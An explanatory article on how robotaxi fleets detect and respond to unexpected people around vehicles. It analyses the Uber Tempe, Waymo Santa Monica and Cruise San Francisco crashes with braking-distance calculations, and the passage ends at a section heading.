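# How driverless fleets detect and respond to unexpected people in and around vehicles

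## What a driverless fleet is and who watches over it

A driverless fleet is a group of vehicles that one operator runs to carry passengers or goods with no human driver on board. The best-known example is the robotaxi service, in which a customer books a car through a phone app and it drives them to the address they chose. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest such service in the United States. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox compete with it there, while Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run large fleets in China and abroad.

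These services take booked riders from one place to another. An unexpected person is anyone in, on, under or near the vehicle whose presence or behaviour the ordinary trip does not provide for, such as a child who runs out between parked cars, a stranger in the trunk, a passenger who will not wake up, or a firefighter who waves the car back. Most such encounters are ordinary in a city. Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley researcher who studies driverless cars and the policy around them, made this point about crowds in *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a New York Times article from August 2026 reprinted by the Malaysian newspaper The Star. He argued that tens of thousands of people at a marathon or a festival are a normal weekend, however strange the scene may be for the software.

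### The main fleets

Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), up from 3,000 in February, when it reported over 400,000 rides a week (Waymo, 2026, *Advice, not control*). By the end of October it served 15 US cities, with 15 more to follow (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It provided about 500,000 paid trips a week in August, according to The Star. The number is probably higher now, because state data show about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September, about a quarter more than in July and August (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) also reports an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet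 in about ten weeks.

The size of Tesla's fleet is harder to determine. IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) reports that Texas had 1,507 Tesla driverless vehicles and 1,321 Waymo ones on its register in mid-November, but a registered car may not be carrying riders yet. Miles driven are a better comparison. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) compares Tesla's best week, 558,000 driverless miles, with Waymo's weekly average of 3.90 million from April to June. Waymo's figure is about seven times as large, and it is the older of the two.

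Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. By early December it was operating in Austin and Dallas, with Miami to follow on December 10, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel either. *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company won the first US approval to charge for rides in such a vehicle in July 2026, with a cap of 2,500 cars a year. Because these cars have no steering wheel, a police officer or tow crew cannot just get in and drive one away.

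Among the Chinese operators, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on September 30 and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its own announcement, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (Pony AI, 2026). WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in 60-odd cities across 13 countries on July 31, according to *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (虎嗅网, 2026). *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Baidu's service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October and covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter. That is roughly 1.6 million miles a week. These figures don't separate cars with no staff aboard from cars that carry a safety operator, so the driverless part may be smaller.

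Growth on this scale means more encounters with unexpected people, even if the cars get better at handling them. A Waymo spokesperson told the New York Times that the rate of odd cases is falling as the company expands, and an executive cited 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have. Both claims could be true while the total number of incidents rises, because the fleet has grown from only about 700 cars in early 2025. The crash figure also leaves out many of these incidents, since a sleeping rider or a blocked ambulance usually doesn't involve a crash.

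### What the vehicle does by itself

The automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that drive the vehicle without a human. It includes the sensors, the onboard computers and the programs that detect what is around the car, predict how those things will move and choose a path. SAE International, a standards body, defines a scale for such systems from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (driving anywhere a person could). Waymo calls its system Level 4. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), summarises the standard in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026): a Level 4 system handles all the driving and monitoring, but only in certain areas or conditions, and if something fails it must bring the car to a safe stop without anyone taking over.

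Those areas and conditions make up the operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds and conditions in which the makers intend the ADS to drive. A domain might cover the mapped streets of one city, up to a set speed, in rain but not in snow. It mostly describes roads, weather and traffic. If a passenger has a seizure on a dry, well-mapped street at noon, the car is still within its domain, even though the domain hardly covers medical emergencies.

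When a trip cannot or should not continue, the ADS tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. The car may pull over to the curb or, if it can't, stop in its lane. Despite the name, this state does not always minimize risk. If a car stops in fast traffic or across the entrance to a fire station, the risk may be much higher than if it had driven another fifty yards.

### One ride, step by step

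On an ordinary Waymo trip, the customer enters a destination in the app, dispatch software assigns a car and a meeting point, and the car drives there empty. According to Hubbard, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, so for nearly half the distance there was no passenger to report a problem.

At the meeting point, the customer unlocks the car with the phone, gets in and starts the ride. No employee is there to see who gets in or how many people do. On the road, the ADS steers, brakes and chooses lanes. If the software cannot interpret a scene, it sends a request to remote staff, who look at what the car's sensors show and reply. The California data include 161,824 stops in which remote staff helped during the quarter, about four for every 100 rides, so most rides don't involve such help. Riders can also contact the company themselves by pressing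 a button in the car.

At the destination, the ADS finds a place to pull over and the rider gets out. The car then leaves for its next job or for a depot, where staff clean and charge it.

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, then turned the corner with no one inside. It was travelling at 17 mph when a nine-year-old girl hurried into the road between two cars in a queue. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the automated driving system braked before the car struck her and stopped it in its lane almost immediately afterward. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries. A remote assistance agent some 2,000 miles away in Novi, Michigan, phoned 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the curb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

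### The people behind the vehicle

The agent in Novi provided remote assistance, in which a human elsewhere gives information or advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. For example, an assistant might tell the ADS that the lane to the left of some cones is open, and the ADS then plans the path there. In remote driving, a human elsewhere directly controls the vehicle's steering, braking or acceleration.

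Waymo says that it does not rely on remote drivers and that its ADS can reject the advice it receives. No one watches a given car from start to finish. Instead, remote assistants, about 70 of whom were on duty at a time in February, answer requests that the ADS initiates. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicles, describes this as handing control to a remote operator, which contradicts Waymo's account. His stronger objection is that the cars often fail to recognise that they are in trouble, so he says they send no request. A car that misreads a scene may therefore get no help.

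Seven companies, including Tesla and Zoox, answered a letter that Senator Ed Markey sent in February 2026. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported wide differences in their remote staff's qualifications and response times. None of the companies told Markey how often its remote staff intervene.

Separate rider support staff talk to passengers through the app or the car's speakers, but they don't always answer right away. In May 2026, Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo near San Mateo, California, when it swerved through the cones in a freeway construction zone and sped up in the closed lane. He told the New York Times that he pressed the support button and nobody answered until the car had left the highway.

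Specialists handle crashes and dealings with the police. At Waymo, this is the Event Response Team, which works only from the United States. The team coordinates with emergency crews and manages what happens after a collision. Axios reports that it also arranges towing when needed. In the industry, escalation means passing a situation from the vehicle to remote staff, from remote staff to specialists, or from the operator to the authorities.

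Roadside crews handle problems that remote staff can't fix. They travel to a stuck car and drive or tow it away, if they can reach it. On July 4, 2026, several Waymos ran out of battery in the gridlock around San Francisco's fireworks. The gridlock also blocked the tow trucks, so the cars stayed where they were for two hours.

### What a taxi driver does without being told

A human taxi driver does all of these jobs at once, along with others that nobody writes down. The driver glances at the back seat before pulling away and notices if the last family left a child behind. If a passenger is asleep at the end of the trip, the driver speaks to them, then shakes their shoulder, and can usually tell someone who is drunk from someone who has stopped breathing. After a bump, the driver gets out and looks. When a police officer holds up a palm and then points left, the driver understands, or rolls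 down the window and asks.

A driver does these jobs in seconds and without much thought, but the operator of a driverless fleet has to assign each one to equipment, software or another person and plan the procedure in advance. Cabin cameras can replace the driver's glance if software or a person examines the images. A voice from the speakers can try to wake a sleeper, but nothing on board can shake a shoulder, so if the voice fails, the operator has to send someone, often a paramedic or a police officer. After a collision, the operator relies on the sensors, and on a remote employee who studies their recordings, to determine what the car hit and where that person is now. Software or a remote worker has to interpret a police officer's gesture, and if neither can, the officer needs a phone number to call.

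### Five groups of unexpected people

It helps to sort these people by where they are and what they are doing, since that largely settles what information the operator needs.

1. People in the vehicle's path, such as the girl in Santa Monica or the road workers whom Slade's car wove past.
2. People against or under the vehicle, usually after a crash.
3. People inside without a booking, such as a stranger in the trunk or someone who slips in as a rider gets out.
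4. Riders who are ill, asleep or breaking the rules. They did book the trip, but it makes no allowance for their condition or conduct.
5. Outsiders who obstruct, attack or direct the vehicle. The man who lit a firework in front of a Waymo on July 4 belongs here, and so does a firefighter protecting a hose.

The fifth group is awkward because it mixes people who require different responses. A robber and a police officer may both stand in front of the car with a hand raised and look much the same on camera, but the car should get away from the robber and obey the officer. People also change groups quickly. For example, a pedestrian in the car's path can end up against the car or under it a moment after being hit.

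### The possible responses

A driverless fleet can respond to any unexpected person in six ways, each of which can do harm in the wrong situation. The car can continue, stop, stay still or move away, and the system or its staff can ask a human or call the authorities. Stopping and staying still are separate choices because there may be good reason to move a car that has stopped.

Continuing to drive is the right response to nearly everyone a car passes. It was the wrong response on July 4, when Rose Peterson's Waymo drove over a lit firework, which exploded beneath the car while she and her fiancé were inside. Stopping can also cause problems. That same night, stopped Waymos blocked intersections and delayed some drivers for more than three hours.

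A car that stays still protects a person underneath it, but it also leaves a rider within reach of an attacker at the window and may block an ambulance. In July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator, wrote of "a clear pattern" of autonomous vehicles interfering with police, firefighters and paramedics. Moving away would let the ambulance pass and might protect the rider, but it can injure someone under the car. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a now-defunct General Motors company, tried to pull over with a pedestrian beneath it and dragged her along the road.

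Calling the authorities brings people who can open a door or lift a car, but they take minutes to arrive. An unnecessary call diverts a crew from someone else and can send police to a rider who was only asleep. Asking a remote human is quicker and does less harm if the request proves unnecessary, but it requires software that registers the problem, a working connection and an available staff member. When a child runs out from behind a parked car, there is no time to call anyone, so the ADS has to detect her and brake on its own.

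## Detecting people in the road and deciding to brake

A driverless car goes through several steps before it brakes for a pedestrian. Sensors measure the surroundings. Software finds and labels the objects in those measurements, tracks each one and predicts where it will go. The ADS then chooses a speed and a path, and brakes hard if a collision still looks likely. Each step relies on the one before, so an error between sensing and braking can cause a car to hit someone even if it has a clear view and good brakes.

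Companies publish little about how their current driverless systems detect people in the road and decide to brake. The most detailed public description is of an older system, in the NTSB's final report on a crash in Tempe, Arizona. In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing there killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The software was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel.

### From the sensors to the brakes

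Cameras record colour and shape, which helps to tell a person from a post, but they need light. Lidar measures distance by day or night by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar does the same with radio waves and can also estimate speed. Uber's car had one lidar unit on the roof with a range of more than 100 metres, eight radars that reached up to 180 metres, and eleven cameras. Twelve ultrasonic sensors covered the area within 5 metres of the car. One kind of sensor can make up for another's weakness, though Tesla has long argued that cameras are enough and builds its cars without lidar. None of these sensors can detect a child through a parked SUV, which is tall enough to hide her until she steps out.

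Detection software has to find objects in the sensors' images and distance measurements, and how much evidence it requires is always a compromise. If weak evidence is enough, the car will brake for shadows and plastic bags, but a stricter threshold may cause the software to miss someone who is far away, partly hidden or in an unusual posture, such as lying in the road.

Classification software then labels each object. Uber's used the labels vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", for unknown objects. A wrong label can be nearly as dangerous as a missed detection, because later steps use the label to predict what the object will do.

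Tracking links one sighting of an object to the next and passes on its position, heading and speed. A person who has just come into view has no tracking history, so the software may have little information about which way they are going. The same problem occurs if the software treats an object it has been tracking as a new one.

Prediction software uses an object's label and history to estimate its likely paths. Uber's software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were already in the car's way. Under those rules, the car would not have slowed for a child crouching at the edge of a lane if the software had labelled her "other", because it would have predicted that she would stay there.

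The software did not assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". However, according to the final report, the software could predict a midblock crossing from a person's movement, but only if it had continuously detected that person and labelled them a pedestrian.

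When a person's predicted path crosses the car's, the planning software changes the car's speed or steers around the person. It normally does this gently, but if the prediction comes late, emergency braking is the only option left.

Uber had put tight limits on emergency braking. The software could slow the car by at most 7 m/s², and it could only build up to that rate gradually. It also waited for one second after recognising an emergency, to check the hazard, work out another path or let the human operator take over. Uber said it added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If even the maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the software did not brake hard to make the impact less severe. It sounded an alert, began to slow the car gradually and left any further action to the operator.

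### The last six seconds in Tempe

Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at about 10 p.m., 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The Uber was approaching at about 44 mph. The NTSB reconstructed how the software labelled her and the path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
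| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, despite the darkness, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. But each time the software changed her label, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions. It therefore treated her as a series of new objects, each either standing still or about to travel along the road, although she was walking steadily across it. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, so it never used its one means of predicting a midblock crossing.

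At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path, the plan no longer worked and the one-second delay began. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. She turned the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, when the car was travelling at 39 mph. The Volvo's factory-fitted system for avoiding pedestrians was off because Uber's setup disabled it whenever the test software drove.

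Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake at the permitted maximum even when that can only make a collision less severe. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This was Uber's assessment of its own repair, but the distances calculated below make it credible.

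Uber's 2018 design treated a human as the main safeguard in an emergency. In a driverless car, the ADS has to do that job as well.

### How speed and distance determine the impact

Once the brakes are on, a standard formula gives the speed at which the car reaches a person:

v² = v₀² − 2ad

Here v₀ is the speed when braking starts, a is the deceleration, d is the distance the car covers while braking and v is the speed at the end of that distance. If the right-hand side is zero or less, the car stops within the distance d. Before the brakes act, the car covers v₀t, where t is the reaction time, so the full stopping distance is v₀t + v₀²/(2a). Doubling the speed doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

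In Tempe, the car needed about 29 metres (94 feet) to stop from 44.8 mph at Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s². It was 243 feet from the point of impact with 3.9 seconds remaining, so a correct prediction then would have left more than twice the distance it needed to stop. With 1.2 seconds remaining, it was about 73 feet away, based on the recorded speeds. Braking at 7 m/s² from there would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 17 mph. The actual speed would have been somewhat higher because brakes take time to build up force. Even so, the decision not to brake for a collision the car couldn't avoid meant that it hit her much harder.

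### The Santa Monica collision

In the Santa Monica collision of January 23, 2026, the Waymo had about one second to respond, compared with more than five seconds for the software in Tempe.

The NTSB's preliminary account, released on March 3, draws on video from the school's surveillance camera and the car's own cameras. At about 8:30 a.m., in clear weather and on a dry road, the empty Waymo turned left from the stop sign in front of the school onto 24th Street and drove north. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane to enter the same intersection. The nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth by its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She moved toward the front of that vehicle and quickly crossed the road between it and a Chevrolet Suburban stopped ahead. The Waymo was coming from the front of the queue, so the tall Suburban stood between the girl and the Waymo's sensors.

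The car braked from 17 mph, struck her near its front-right headlight and was still braking as she fell. She walked to the east curb and did not need an ambulance. After calling 911, the remote assistance agent directed the car to the curb north of the crash site, where it waited for the police.

Other accounts differ on some details. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the regulator's inquiry, describes a child running out from behind a double-parked SUV, with several other double-parked vehicles nearby, whereas the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that police told the paper the child had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from an on-duty crossing guard.

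Waymo is the only source for the impact speed. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), a blog post from the week after the crash, Waymo said that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. A copy of Waymo's crash report to the regulator, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists a speed of 6 mph, but this isn't independent confirmation because the figure also comes from Waymo. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed.

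Nobody has published how hard the car braked either. Assume 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. In metres per second, 17 mph is 7.60 and 6 mph is 2.68, so the distance covered under braking was

d = (7.60² − 2.68²) / (2 × 7) ≈ 3.6 metres

or about 12 feet, which took 0.7 seconds. A complete stop from 17 mph would have taken 4.1 metres. The car was therefore about half a metre short of missing her. If it braked at 9 m/s², close to the best that police thought the Volvo could do on the road in Tempe, the braking distance falls to 2.8 metres and the shortfall to 0.4.

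At 15 mph, the car would have stopped before reaching her if it had begun to brake at the same spot, just as hard. Braking at a fixed rate over a fixed distance always takes the same amount off the square of the speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph took off 17² − 6² = 253, so the car would have stopped in time from any speed below the square root of 253, or 15.9 mph. This result does not depend on the assumed deceleration.

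This calculation holds the scene fixed, but a slower car would have been farther back when the girl stepped out, giving her longer to cross. She came from the car's left and its right front corner hit her, so she had already passed most of its width. A car arriving slightly later might have missed her altogether, while one arriving at another moment might have hit her harder.

### Whether 17 mph was too fast

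Waymo defended its car in a blog post, saying a peer-reviewed model showed that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl faster, at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a 14 mph impact carries more than five times the energy of a 6 mph one. If the figures are right, the car's quick braking probably spared her a worse injury.

By the same formula, the modelled human would have braked for only 1.3 metres before contact at 7 m/s², compared with 3.6 metres for the car. A car travelling at 17 mph covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds, so Waymo's comparison implies that its car started braking only about that much earlier than the modelled human would have, if both braked equally hard.

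NHTSA opened its inquiry, PE26001, on January 28. According to the opening document, the agency is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given that it was close to an elementary school at drop-off time with young pedestrians around. The agency knew that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. It said it would examine how the automated driving system is meant to behave in and near school zones, including whether it keeps to the speed limit, and how Waymo responded after the impact. The inquiry covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles running the same generation of software.

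Philip Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo's model starts when the child becomes visible, so it leaves out any caution the driver owed before then. A careful human would already have slowed down. He described a child appearing between stopped cars outside a school in the morning as "a Friday at school dropoff". In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he similarly noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

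We can test his argument with the formula if we assume that the car took 0.25 seconds from the girl's appearance to the start of braking. That figure is a guess, since Waymo has not published it. She would then have come into view about 5.5 metres ahead. In the test, the modelled human takes 0.3 seconds longer to start braking, the distance and the braking stay the same, and only the approach speed varies.

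| Approach speed | Automated car (0.25 s) | Modelled human (0.55 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits at 21 mph | Hits at 25 mph, before braking |
| 20 mph | Hits at 13 mph | Hits at 19 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits at 6 mph | Hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops with 0.6 m to spare | Hits at 10 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops with 2.1 m to spare | Stops with 0.5 m to spare |

Waymo is right that the automated car does better than a human at any given speed. But a human driving at 12 mph stops in time despite reacting more slowly, while the automated car at 17 mph hits the child. Varying the guessed 0.25 seconds between zero and half a second makes little difference, since the human can still stop from somewhere between 12 and 13.5 mph. Koopman's argument holds if a careful driver would have been going that slowly.

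In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies autonomous vehicles, said that Waymos follow the speed limit in school zones, unlike many humans, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. The top row of the table supports him, since a human driving at the posted limit of 25 mph would have hit the child before touching the brakes. The comparison therefore depends heavily on which human driver is chosen. Waymo chose one who is perfectly attentive but approaches at the same speed as its car, which sets a high standard for reflexes but not for judgment.

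The NTSB places the crash in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of an adjacent zone with a 15 mph limit. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier, in the slower zone, but the evidence for this is weak. The car had just turned from a stop sign and may still have been gaining speed. On the assumptions above, it had about 7 metres between the end of the slower zone and the girl's appearance, enough to go from 15 to 17 mph at an ordinary acceleration of about 1 m/s². The NTSB has not published the car's speed at the boundary.

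Video would help answer several of these questions. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Axios that Waymo should release it, particularly to show what the child was doing before she emerged. If the car's cameras could pick up an opening door or a child's head moving behind the Suburban's windows, the ADS had a warning that Waymo's account doesn't mention. If they couldn't, the case for more caution rests on the general risk of driving past a school at half past eight.

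### Choosing a speed for someone who is still hidden

The stopping formula also gives the highest speed from which a car can stop within a given distance. If the nearest place from which someone could step out is d metres ahead, the car can stop in time as long as v₀t + v₀²/2a is no more than d. With a reaction time of 0.25 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the maximum speed is about 23 mph if that place is 10 metres ahead, 15 mph if it is 5 metres ahead, and 11 mph if it is 3 metres ahead.

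Applied strictly, this rule would slow traffic to a crawl. When a car passes a queue, the next gap may be only a metre away, and no useful speed guarantees that the car could stop for a person stepping out of it. The designers of an ADS therefore have to decide how likely it is that someone is behind each obstacle and how much risk to accept. Human drivers make the same judgment, usually without noticing. Driving past parked trucks at 25 mph may be reasonable outside a warehouse on a Sunday. The same speed is harder to justify past a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time, because nearly every car has a child in it who is about to get out.

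Besides slowing down, a car can prepare by moving sideways, away from the queue, if its lane is wide enough. A child who runs at 3 metres per second takes a third of a second to cross an extra metre of open road. That is about as much time as the automated car gained over Waymo's modelled human, and the car gains it without better sensors or brakes. The operator can also send cars by another street at certain hours. Koopman suggested that Waymo should arguably have kept away from schools while it was under scrutiny for driving past stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over the issue in November.

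The same problem arises with adults in parked cars. On January 17, 2026, a Zoox robotaxi hit a car door that a driver had opened into its path, and may have slightly injured the driver's hand. Zoox said that its vehicle identified the opening door and tried to avoid it, but that contact was unavoidable. Koopman replied that a careful driver who had just seen someone park on a busy shopping street might have expected the door to open, and would have slowed or moved over in advance. He conceded that without video, outsiders can't tell whether the Zoox had any such cue.

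NHTSA has asked Waymo for much of the information that would show how its cars handle hidden people. Waymo's formal reply reproduces the agency's questions, which cover how the company maps school zones and sets speeds in them, how often each car has driven through one, and how its software detects and classifies "children and groups of children". NHTSA also requested video of the 30 seconds before contact, alongside a rendering of the car's planned path and the paths it had predicted for the people around it. Those predictions would show whether the ADS had allowed for a child behind the Suburban before she appeared. The public copy of the reply leaves the answers blank. NHTSA does not appear to have announced any finding in PE26001 since then. In early September, the NTSB still described its account as preliminary and had not determined a probable cause.

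## Knowing that someone is under or against the vehicle after a crash

The girl in Santa Monica got up and walked to the curb, so the car could clearly move without touching her again. When someone doesn't get up, the operator has to work out where that person is before the car moves. They may be lying in front of the bumper, beside a wheel or under the floor, and a car that pulls away can crush or drag them. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman in San Francisco in October 2023. The records of that crash are the most detailed account of how an automated driving system can lose track of someone it has just hit.

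### Why a car loses track of someone it has hit

A car's body blocks much of a roof sensor's view of the ground next to the car. Suppose a lidar sits 1.9 metres above the road and 2 metres behind the front bumper, and the front edge of the hood is 1 metre high. The lidar's lowest line of sight over the hood drops 0.9 metres over those 2 metres, so it meets the road 2.2 metres ahead of the bumper. A person lying in the road, whose body rises about 0.3 metres above it, would disappear from the lidar's view once the car came within about 1.6 metres. Sensors mounted lower on the body can cover some of this area, but outward-facing ones can't detect anyone underneath the car.

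Tracking is also likely to fail at the moment of impact. A collision changes a person's height, outline and speed within a fraction of a second. It may leave them touching a vehicle, so the measurements of the two merge. If the software then treats the result as a new object, as Uber's did in Tempe whenever it reclassified an object, it loses the history that would have identified a pedestrian.

The car's motion offers some evidence of a collision, but hitting a person barely slows a car. If an 1,800 kg car hits a 70 kg person at 18.6 mph and carries them along, it slows to 17.9 mph (18.6 × 1,800/1,870). Hard braking slows the car by the same 0.7 mph in less than a twentieth of a second. An accelerometer can register the jolt, but potholes and curbs cause jolts too. A wheel may slip because a body is obstructing it or because the road is icy.

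Most bumps are harmless, so software that responded to every scrape as if someone were under the car would nearly always be wrong. For example, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded US research institute IIHS, reports that federal rules until 2025 counted it as a crash if an automated car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

### The Cruise crash, second by second

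After the crash, Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical causes and a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission after redacting parts of Exponent's. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines and draws engineering lessons from them. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show the company in the best possible light, since Cruise commissioned them to regain trust.

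At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets, in the right lane beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

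| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is travelling at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it has reached about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking; the robotaxi is at 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's tracking of her becomes intermittent |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan |
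| −0.78 | She lands face down in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of contact; it is at 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The ADS commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, with her underneath, and reaches 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Wheel slip triggers the traction control |
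| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good, about 20 feet farther on |

The ADS had tracked the woman correctly for 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. Nearly two seconds before impact, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision. But the ADS checked only whether either of them would enter its own path, not whether they might hit each other or where she might go if they did.

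Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for more than doubling its speed earlier, while the woman was in its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. He considers this inconsistent with a California law that requires drivers to slow down for people in a crosswalk, but the law also allows other action to protect the pedestrian, so a violation isn't certain. His stronger argument is about engineering. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to respond when something unpredicted happened. The self-driving-car commentator Brad Templeton makes a similar point in *Waymo Fatality Likely Not-At-Fault* (2026), noting that the robotaxi was empty and had nobody behind it at the light, so a gentler start would have inconvenienced no one.

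In the last second before contact, the software identified the woman only intermittently. It finally braked in response to an unidentified obstacle on the road ahead, but the car slowed by only 0.5 mph before hitting her. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the car braked aggressively, but according to Koopman the hard braking came after the impact.

### Two errors that set the car moving again

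Cruise had separate software for detecting collisions and choosing a response. The software estimated a collision's severity from the type of object and which side of the car had hit it. It treated anything that wasn't a vehicle or another large object as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person without a vehicle around them. The trouble identifying the woman therefore made no difference at this stage, but the location of the impact did.

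To find that location, the software looked up where it had last tracked the object. By then, most of the woman was too close to the car for the lidar to detect. Only a raised leg, bent outward toward the next lane, was still in view. The track did not match her real position, and the software recorded an impact on the side of the car instead of the front.

The ADS was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person. After this supposed side impact, it was designed to make an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the lane nearest the curb. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the ADS did not classify the location as suitable for stopping. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. With a correct map, it would probably have stayed still even though the ADS had mistaken the collision for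 a side impact.

Over the next seven seconds, the car's sensors recorded a good deal of evidence that someone was under it. A wide-angle camera on the left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The ADS briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The traction control came on because her body was resisting the car's motion, and Koopman infers from the wheel data that the left front wheel spun at perhaps 20 mph.

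A safeguard against mechanical faults ended the dragging. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, so the ADS entered a "degraded state", its mode for malfunctions, and slowed the car to a stop over three seconds. It never determined that a person was underneath. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, reportedly told colleagues the next day that the car could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block to find a place to pull over.

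Exponent concluded that the car moved the second time because it wrongly detected a side impact, which Exponent named as the root cause. Koopman puts more weight on the design, which allowed a car to drive off on its own after hitting something it could not identify. The two explanations are compatible, but Koopman's applies more widely, because correcting the map and the impact location would prevent a repeat of this crash, but other errors could still set a car moving with someone beneath it.

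Nobody has published how much of the woman's injury came from the Nissan, the robotaxi's first impact or the dragging.

### What the remote staff saw

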